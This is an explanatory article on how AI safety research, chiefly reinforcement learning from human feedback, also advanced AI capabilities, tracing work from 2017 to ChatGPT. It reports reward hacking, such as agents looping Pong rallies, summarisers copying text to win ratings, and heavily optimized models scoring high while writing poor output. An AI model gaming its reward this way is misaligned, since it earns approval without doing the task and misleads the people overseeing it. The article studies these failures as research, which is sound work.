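# Capability externalities of AI safety research on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability

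## What a capability externality is and how one can be judged

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Some of that research has also made AI systems more capable. A capability externality is an advance in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. The word "externality" comes from economics, where it means a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a transaction.

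Most of the argument is about three bodies of work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of calculation used to train it, known as compute. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI did much of the early work in all three, and they still disagree about whether it has done more to make AI safe than to speed up its development.

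### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that produces text piece by piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages follow that pattern.

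Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce text that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics or computer code, a program can check the answer instead of a human rater. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access.

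Fine-tuning needs less computing than pre-training but much more human labour. According to the same survey, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger. Much safety work also involves fine-tuning, so safety and capabilities research now overlap at this stage of training.

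### Where safety work shades into capabilities work

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems among general capabilities. It divides safety research into four areas: making systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring them for hidden or dangerous behaviour, alignment (reducing hazards in the models themselves, such as dishonesty or harmful goals), and reducing risks in the society around them. Capabilities are distinct from safety because a model, like a person, could be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

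In practice, safety is hard to separate from capabilities. A common definition of alignment is getting a system to do what its maker or user intends, and makers intend their systems to be good at things. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program: one that wins more games is more capable, and it also does more of what its programmer wanted. Truthfulness also overlaps with capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy, calibration (being confident only when right) and honesty, and accuracy is a general capability. Training a model on what users prefer also tends to make it more capable, since users prefer smarter models. Work on capabilities can improve safety too. Pre-training, which nobody invented for safety, makes models more robust to unusual inputs.

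The AI company Anthropic has dealt with this by adding a category. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). Anthropic places RLHF under alignment capabilities. It grants that RLHF generates economic value but maintains that it was safety research. Anthropic has an interest in this classification because it sells models trained with such methods, but the three-way split is still useful. Labels are a poor guide in any case, since *Safetywashing* (2024) describes papers that readers accept as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released them, but would have considered ordinary capabilities papers if someone else had written them.

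*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives examples of research that advanced both safety and capability, in contrast to an older view that the two conflict. In that view, making a model safer means accepting worse performance or higher cost, a loss usually called the alignment tax. When a safety method also improves performance, the tax is negative. A developer then needs no persuading to adopt the method, which is good for safety, and the improvement in performance is itself a capability externality.

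Hendrycks and Mazeika, who introduced the term "capabilities externalities", explain it with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on a safety test. Model B has a better score and the same general ability as A. Model C has the better score but is also more capable generally, and that extra ability is the externality. They do not call it bad in itself, because a more capable model may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, though it may also do more damage if misused. They propose reporting, for any new method, both the change in the safety score and the change in a standard measure of ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. They also recommend that safety researchers avoid such externalities where they can, but this recommendation remains in dispute.

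### Three routes to faster AI

Two test scores can show only what has changed inside the model. Safety work can also speed AI up without changing any score.

The scores do capture one route, the development of a better technique. Suppose a researcher develops a method for making a system behave well on inputs unlike anything in its training, as one step in a longer plan for alignment. *Some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone else can use the same method to make a product work in new domains and ignore the rest of the plan.

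Safety research can also advance capabilities by making AI products easier to sell. Fine-tuning may add little to what the underlying network could do in principle and still make it far easier to use. That attracts customers, whose money pays for more computing and staff. Most of the dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT concerns this route. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, accepts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the method makes AI more useful, but thinks its effect on dangerous capabilities is indirect and small.

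Finally, safety work can draw attention or investment to the field. A paper showing that larger models improve predictably is evidence about future danger, but it is also a reason to spend money on a larger model. Anthropic writes that scaling laws helped justify training GPT-3. One commenter on the LessWrong post also suggests that discussions of self-improving AI may have led some people to pursue research useful for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. This is the hardest of the three routes to check because claims about what inspired someone rest mostly on recollection, whereas a technique can be tested with and without its new ingredient and a company has sales figures.

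### Four questions to put to each case

Whatever the route, judging a case means answering four questions:

1. What did the work contribute?
2. How soon would others have done it?
3. How much time did it gain?
4. Did the harm from that speed-up exceed the safety benefit?

People often answer the opening question and stop there. A method can be in every AI product on the market and still have changed very little, because someone else was about to find it. What matters for the later questions is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who measures the good a person does in the same way. Nuño Sempere, in *Shapley values* (2019), writes it as a formula:

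Counterfactual impact of an agent = value of the world − value of the world without the agent

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same work soon anyway. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method, every company adopts it, and research across the whole field then runs 5 percent faster. This is a large contribution by any measure of use, but another laboratory was one year from the same discovery. Without the safety team, the field would have spent twelve months at the old pace and then sped up. During those twelve months the method adds 5 percent of a year's progress, or 0.6 of a month's work at the old pace. The field at its new pace covers that work in about 17 days, so every later milestone arrives about 17 days sooner, however long the method stays in use. If the nearest rival had been ten years behind, the same contribution would have brought forward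 any milestone more than ten years away by between five and six months. The gain could be zero if the milestone must wait for something else, such as a chip factory still under construction.

People disagree about how replaceable safety researchers are. Christiano expects their accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress, since they are few, are not trying to speed things up, and work in a field where extra people bring diminishing returns. The LessWrong post on dual use starts from a similar head count, roughly 300 alignment researchers against 300,000 people working on AI, but then narrows the comparison. A leading machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that subfield, and few of those papers were concerned with very powerful AI. The post estimates that a safety researcher's real competition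 is about ten people. It calls this a "guesstimate", but the estimate shows why the thousand-to-one ratio is weaker evidence of replaceability than it seems. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, another LessWrong post, argues that researchers who want to advance only the abilities that help safety can't easily claim all at once that such work is very tractable, that it overlaps with general capabilities, and that no easy capability gains remain.

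The counterfactual effects of several contributors also do not always sum to their combined effect. Suppose a product needs a base model, a feedback method and a free chat window, each from a different team, and brings some milestone 30 days closer. If any one team were missing, there would be no product, so each team's counterfactual effect is the full 30 days. These effects total 90 days, although the actual speed-up is 30. The total can also be too low. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a counterfactual difference and, by this measure, neither gets credit for it. In Sempere's AI example, ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it to the public. The first release does the damage, but none of the ten makes a counterfactual difference, because the other nine would have done it anyway.

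His alternative is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined. In the three-team example, only the last team to join adds anything, and each team comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 10 days. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. This is a sensible way to share credit or blame, but a researcher who wants to know what would change if she didn't do the work still needs the counterfactual.

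In the comments under Christiano's essay, one participant complained that a critic's way of assigning influence, if applied to every important product and decision, would explain far more than all the variation in AI investment. Another replied with the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company alone, so each is responsible for all of it. Responsibility counted this way can add up to more than 100%, but the example applies only to contributors who were necessary, and that has to be shown for each of them.

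Replaceability also reduces the benefits counted in the fourth question. If another laboratory would have developed RLHF a year later, both the capability speed-up and the safety gained from having the method early were limited to what a year's lead could bring. Defenders and critics of the work therefore have to make the same assumption about replaceability when they count its harms as when they count its benefits.

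### Why speed matters, and to whom

In this debate, "timelines" means the time remaining until AI systems reach some stated, very high level of capability. The most common worry about shortening them is that safety research will run out of time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI at each level of capability for safety research before a stronger system replaces it. Shorter timelines also leave less time for efforts that depend more on time than on the number of people involved. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* lists as examples advocating a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique and developing ways to verify how others use their computing power.

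Two recent papers model this worry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain after an 18-month takeoff. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability, and it can continue while capability research pauses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that spreading the same gains over more months adds to the danger that accrues with time but does not change the danger that comes with each step up in capability. Slowing down therefore reduces the total danger only if the extra safety knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months of exposure raise it. These results follow from the models' assumptions, and they depend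 heavily on the assumption that safety research continues during a slowdown.

An increase in the number of competitors is a separate concern. It was the main worry of one critic in the comments under Christiano's essay, who argued that large companies racing one another would be less careful and would make regulation harder. Someone else replied that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

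Others think earlier progress can be harmless or even helpful. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when people can study systems much closer to being dangerous, so losing a week years before then would matter little. He also warns of an overhang, meaning capability that is possible but unused and can therefore arrive suddenly later. On this view, holding back useful methods leaves people underestimating AI for longer and makes later progress more abrupt. Anthropic similarly argues that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers without access to such models cannot develop those methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika are not persuaded that safety researchers therefore need to advance capabilities themselves. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require stronger models, and that researchers can work on the others once the rest of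 the field has built such models.

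## Learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2020

RLHF started with video games and simulated robots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, it is unclear what the rule should be, and an approximate one often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing the job. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this problem to the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from what people value. Most of them worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. They addressed the problem by learning the reward from people's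 choices between examples of behaviour.

### How the method works

One existing alternative was to demonstrate the task, but a person can't demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. Another was to have a person hand out the rewards directly. That would cost far too much, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to stand in for the person, and ran three processes side by side:

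1. The agent practises, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marks which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't tell.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons, and its updated predictions go back to the agent.

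The reward model gives a number to every moment in a clip. Let R₁ be the total for the first clip and R₂ the total for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73 percent. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the penalty is 0.31. If they pick the second, which had a predicted probability of 27 percent, the penalty is 1.31 and the adjustment is larger. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published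 the underlying formula in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict how often one player will beat another from the difference between their ratings.

The researchers asked people for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. To allow for mistakes such as pressing the wrong button, they assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the 73 percent in the example to 71. They trained several reward models, usually three, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

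### Games, robots and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a short description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. For comparison, the researchers also ran the method with a program instead of people, which always chose the clip with the higher true score, and trained other agents directly on the true score.

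On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true score. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true score, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human judgement helped most with a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their choices taught it more than the standing bonus in the hand-written reward.

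Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes other cars, which it must do to score. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

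The researchers then tried behaviours that had no score, making the comparisons themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

The human time required had been the obstacle to training agents with human feedback, and learning from preferences cut it by about a factor of a thousand. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. One Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. At those prices, reducing human time further would have brought little benefit.

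One test also showed how the method can fail. A program that knew the true score replaced the human raters, and all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The agent later reached situations that the reward model had never seen. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

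### From games to language

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that he considered using simulated feedback when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people immediately. Christiano planned to move quickly to language models, and in mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, built a prototype on an older type of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined around the same time and in 2018 started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were building GPT-2. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he now says was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

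The team's first results came in September 2019 with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Raters saw the beginning of a text and four possible continuations, and picked the best. The reward model was a copy of the language model, altered to produce a score, because judging text requires some grasp of language.

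A language model that trains only to raise its score soon stops writing normal text. Without any restraint, the team's model produced strings of repeated words that the reward model rated highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

Reward used in training = reward model's score − β × ln(p_new / p_original)

Here p_new is the probability the model in training assigns to a piece of text, p_original is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries, the team set β to 0.1. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain summary, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.46. The team scaled the scores so that the original model's outputs averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a penalty of 0.46 is substantial. The average of this logarithm over the new model's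 outputs is called the KL divergence. The penalty keeps the text fluent and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

For simple matters of style, the method needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach the model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. Raters preferred its cheerful continuations to the untuned model's 88 percent of the time, and its descriptive ones 86 percent of the time. They also preferred the cheerful model to one trained with an automatic detector of positive reviews 77 percent of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference.

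The method worked less well for summaries, despite high ratings. After 60,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of posts from the discussion site Reddit and 84 percent of news articles. But the model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news. Raters liked summaries that were just the first three sentences of the original even better. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to mark down inaccuracy but had given no such instruction about copying. Copied sentences are usually true and easy for a rater in a hurry to check. The researchers concluded that raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

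A programming mistake caused a worse failure by reversing the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that raters would score lowest. The instructions told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

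### Better raters, and too much optimization

Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Its next project had the narrower aim of summarising Reddit posts well, and it put far more effort into working with the raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They collected comparisons in large batches, whereas the 2019 project had collected them continuously during training. Raters ended up agreeing with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement among the researchers themselves.

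The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. The main comparison was with supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Raters preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. The feedback-trained models' longer summaries account for part of the advantage, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time. Though trained only on Reddit, the same model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of equal size trained on news summaries.

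This is good evidence that human feedback made these models more useful, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary, because Stiennon and colleagues never compared it with an equal investment in better examples. If their raters had spent their thousands of hours writing excellent summaries for the model to imitate, supervised fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap. The researchers acknowledged this and explained that the test would have cost too much. Training was also expensive, taking the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor for the larger model.

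The researchers also tested the effect of optimizing too heavily for predicted reward. Using an early reward model, they trained a series of language models with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the original model. A little optimization produced summaries that raters preferred. With more, the summaries got worse, and eventually higher predicted scores went with lower human ratings. The most heavily optimized model wrote long, odd, poor summaries that still gave the rough gist of the post. Optimizing for ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, failed in the same way, but sooner and at a lower level of quality. A reward model is thus a better target than the measures it replaced, but it still fails when optimized heavily enough. The experiment gave safety researchers a real example of a problem they had long worried about in theory, in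 which a system scores well while performing badly.

The team made its method easy for others to use by releasing code and a small tuned model in 2019 and a set of 64,832 comparisons in 2020. According to Christiano, the 2020 work made the method seem ready for use in products. Some team members under Ryan Lowe then began applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

### A first step towards debate and amplification

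The developers of RLHF did not regard it as a full solution to alignment. A rater can compare two backflips or two short summaries, but may be unable to tell which of two bridge designs is safer. If AI systems take on work that people can't judge, training on human ratings will reward whatever looks good. The developers had two main ideas for using AI to help people judge such work.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems debate each other before a human judge. In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle. The judge never sees the thousands of other considerations,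 because each system has an incentive to raise the most damaging one. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A mathematical example shows how a weak judge could check a very large calculation. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They keep splitting the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Judging answers directly covers only the class NP, where a correct answer is quick to verify. Irving and colleagues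 offered this as an analogy and left open whether people would make good judges. Their one experiment used a weak image classifier as the judge instead of a person. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to the classifier, and the contest raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when it saw six pixels.

The other idea, amplification, is to build the training signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier parts of it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In one version, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a person answers questions with a model's help, and the model then trains to imitate their joint answers. The improved model helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The 2018 experiments were on algorithmic problems and did not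 involve natural language.

Debate and amplification both needed the preference work. People can't judge every debate in a training run of millions, so Irving and colleagues planned to train a model to predict the judge's verdict, as in the 2017 method. Both ideas also needed models that could discuss things in ordinary language, and Ziegler and colleagues cited them as reasons for working on text. According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on costly human judgements was impractical, and so took no interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to remove that objection. Safety researchers have also given other reasons for the preference work. Human feedback seemed better than the likely alternative, in which companies would train ever stronger systems on automatic rewards alone. It would also provide a realistic baseline for more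 elaborate methods, which are worth having only if they beat plain feedback.

Christiano wrote his account in 2023, after the method had become controversial, but the 2018 and 2019 papers give the same rationale, so he did not invent it afterwards. The researchers were also open about the commercial side. Ziegler and colleagues called the work important for both capability and safety, and explained that supervised training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes once it is producing its own text. Stiennon and colleagues listed dialogue, translation and question answering among possible uses. They warned that the techniques could help someone build a manipulative model or put many people out of work, but their discussion of broader impacts does not consider whether more useful models would bring dangerous AI sooner.

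Progress on the later steps has been slow. The original debate proposal assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossibly large as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented rules under which an honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest debater with no such limit. Debate is still at the research stage, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Plain feedback training was the easiest part of the team's plan to sell and the first to reach products.

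### Who else was working on it

Learning from human judgement is older than the 2017 paper. Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) begins its short history with TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. A person scored the agent's actions, and the system used the scores to learn a reward that stood in for the person. According to Christiano and colleagues, Knox and Stone worked only on problems simple enough for an agent to learn fairly quickly.

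Researchers had used comparisons before 2017. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues asked for preferences between short stretches of behaviour, much as OpenAI and DeepMind later did, but their feedback came from a simulation and they assumed that the reward measured distance from an ideal way of acting. In papers from 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues fitted a reward to preferences and then optimized it, and Christiano and colleagues say their 2017 method takes the same basic approach. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of possible states, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents learned without hand-picked features. Akrour's group also had people compare whole runs. By switching to short clips, the 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons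 for less than ten times the human effort.

Other researchers trained agents on feedback from real people, but the agents learned only while someone was watching, so the method was impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours to learn.

The safety researchers thus mainly added scale in 2017, together with the engineering that made it work. These descriptions of earlier research come from their own paper, and they had reason to stress how their work differed, but even their account leaves little doubt that the central idea was already in print. It is harder to say how long the step to large networks would have taken without them. Deep networks had learned to play the same seven Atari games by 2013, so for about four years the ingredients were available and nobody combined them in this way. That fits Christiano's recollection that most people considered the approach impractical. On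 the other hand, researchers were already scaling up related methods, such as learning a reward from demonstrations, and the TAMER line of work was moving in the same direction. *Deep TAMER*, on training agents interactively in high-dimensional settings, appeared only three months after the 2017 paper, which makes a delay of many years hard to believe, at least for games.

In language, other researchers were closer to the same method. The 2019 OpenAI paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which Lambert lists as the first use of RLHF on language models, cites earlier experiments that trained translation and dialogue systems on human ratings or reactions. Its drift penalty came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. In the same year, Florian Böhm and colleagues published a paper at a language processing conference in which they trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries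 and used reinforcement learning to optimize a summariser against it. Raters preferred the results to those of a system trained on ROUGE. The OpenAI team used more compute, larger language models and a wider range of tasks, but the core of the method was the same. Christiano's failed prototype of 2017 suggests that the main obstacle had been the quality of the language models. Once those improved, two groups arrived at the method within months of each other.

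The 2020 summarisation project had no close rival. Stiennon and colleagues named the 2019 OpenAI paper and Böhm's as the most closely related work, and neither had produced a summariser of comparable quality. Much of the improvement came from larger models and careful management of raters, which any well-funded laboratory could have copied once it had a reason to pay for them.

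## How much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a little over two years after its project on summarising Reddit posts. In between, the company's alignment team built InstructGPT, which extended the same training method from summaries to almost any customer request. ChatGPT grew out of that work, but it also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, fine-tuning on conversations, a chat window and a free website. Any of these could explain its popularity, and their effects are hard to separate because OpenAI introduced several of them at almost the same time.

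### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion weights. Programmers could pay to use it, but it was a base model and often failed to follow instructions. When the InstructGPT team asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned it in three stages:

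1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A reward model with 6 billion weights trained to predict their choices. Ranking is efficient, since putting nine answers in order settles 36 pairs at once.
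3. The supervised model practised on about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score. The researchers kept the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. About 46 percent were requests for a piece of text, such as a short story, and only 8 percent were chat. Contractors had to write the prompts for the first version because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

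The final RLHF run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, a safety team at OpenAI, presented the project as alignment research and called RLHF a building block for methods that might one day work on superhuman systems. They also concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

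### The margin over supervised fine-tuning

The best-known result from the project is that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. At equal size the gap was wide. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and still chose it 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had help from a carefully written introduction to each prompt. (Two of the researchers had spent an hour each competing to write the best one.)

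Those figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-weight model that had only supervised fine-tuning isolates the effect of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred InstructGPT in 73 percent of those comparisons, a clear advantage, though the supervised model still won more than a quarter of them.

This margin probably overstates what RLHF contributes for a given effort. The RLHF model had all the data of the supervised model plus rankings on another 33,000 prompts, and its training run used about twelve times as much compute. As in the 2020 summarisation project, nobody tested how well imitation alone would do if the extra labour went into more and better examples. Other possible biases matter less. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and the results changed little on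 prompts customers had written for GPT-3.

The choice of examples made a large difference too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on the contractors' answers. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and short questions. These two kinds of task made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted.

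On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Its safety gains were less clear. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, about as many when it didn't, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic ones. The researchers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm during training, and they named obedience to users as perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

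RLHF also had a cost. It lowered scores on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning. The training then maximized three terms together:

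Objective = reward model's score − β × ln(p_new / p_original) + γ × ln(p_new of pre-training text)

The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on, and γ sets its weight. Raters liked the resulting models about as much as before. The performance losses shrank on every dataset, and the new model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it remained behind on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well because it sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. For customers, the alignment tax was negative overall, since they got answers they much preferred in exchange for small losses on tests that few of them cared about.

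### Two models that differed by RLHF

OpenAI's commercial models offer a comparison closer to ChatGPT. In 2022 the company trained a new base model, code-davinci-002, on text and billions of lines of code. It then used supervised fine-tuning to make text-davinci-002 from this base, and later made text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning against a reward model (RLHF). Text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT was good because of RLHF, text-davinci-003 should be much better than text-davinci-002.

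*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) tested four OpenAI models on 100 demanding, open-ended summarisation tasks, such as drawing up a timeline of what a news article reports about Ford. Raters ranked the four models' summaries together with one that a person had edited. Each summary scored 5 minus the number of summaries ranked above it.

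| Model | Last stage of training | Overall score (1 to 5) | Factually consistent summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised | 2.34 | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 3.24 | 71% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | RLHF, for chat | 2.90 | 80% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | RLHF | 3.97 | 86% |

On average, text-davinci-003 ranked almost one place higher than text-davinci-002. The gap between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, both trained with RLHF, was nearly as large, so a stronger model improved the ranking about as much as RLHF had. The model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers, gpt-3.5-turbo, ranked below text-davinci-003 overall, though it made fewer factual errors. ChatGPT's appeal therefore did not come from being better overall than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI was already selling to programmers.

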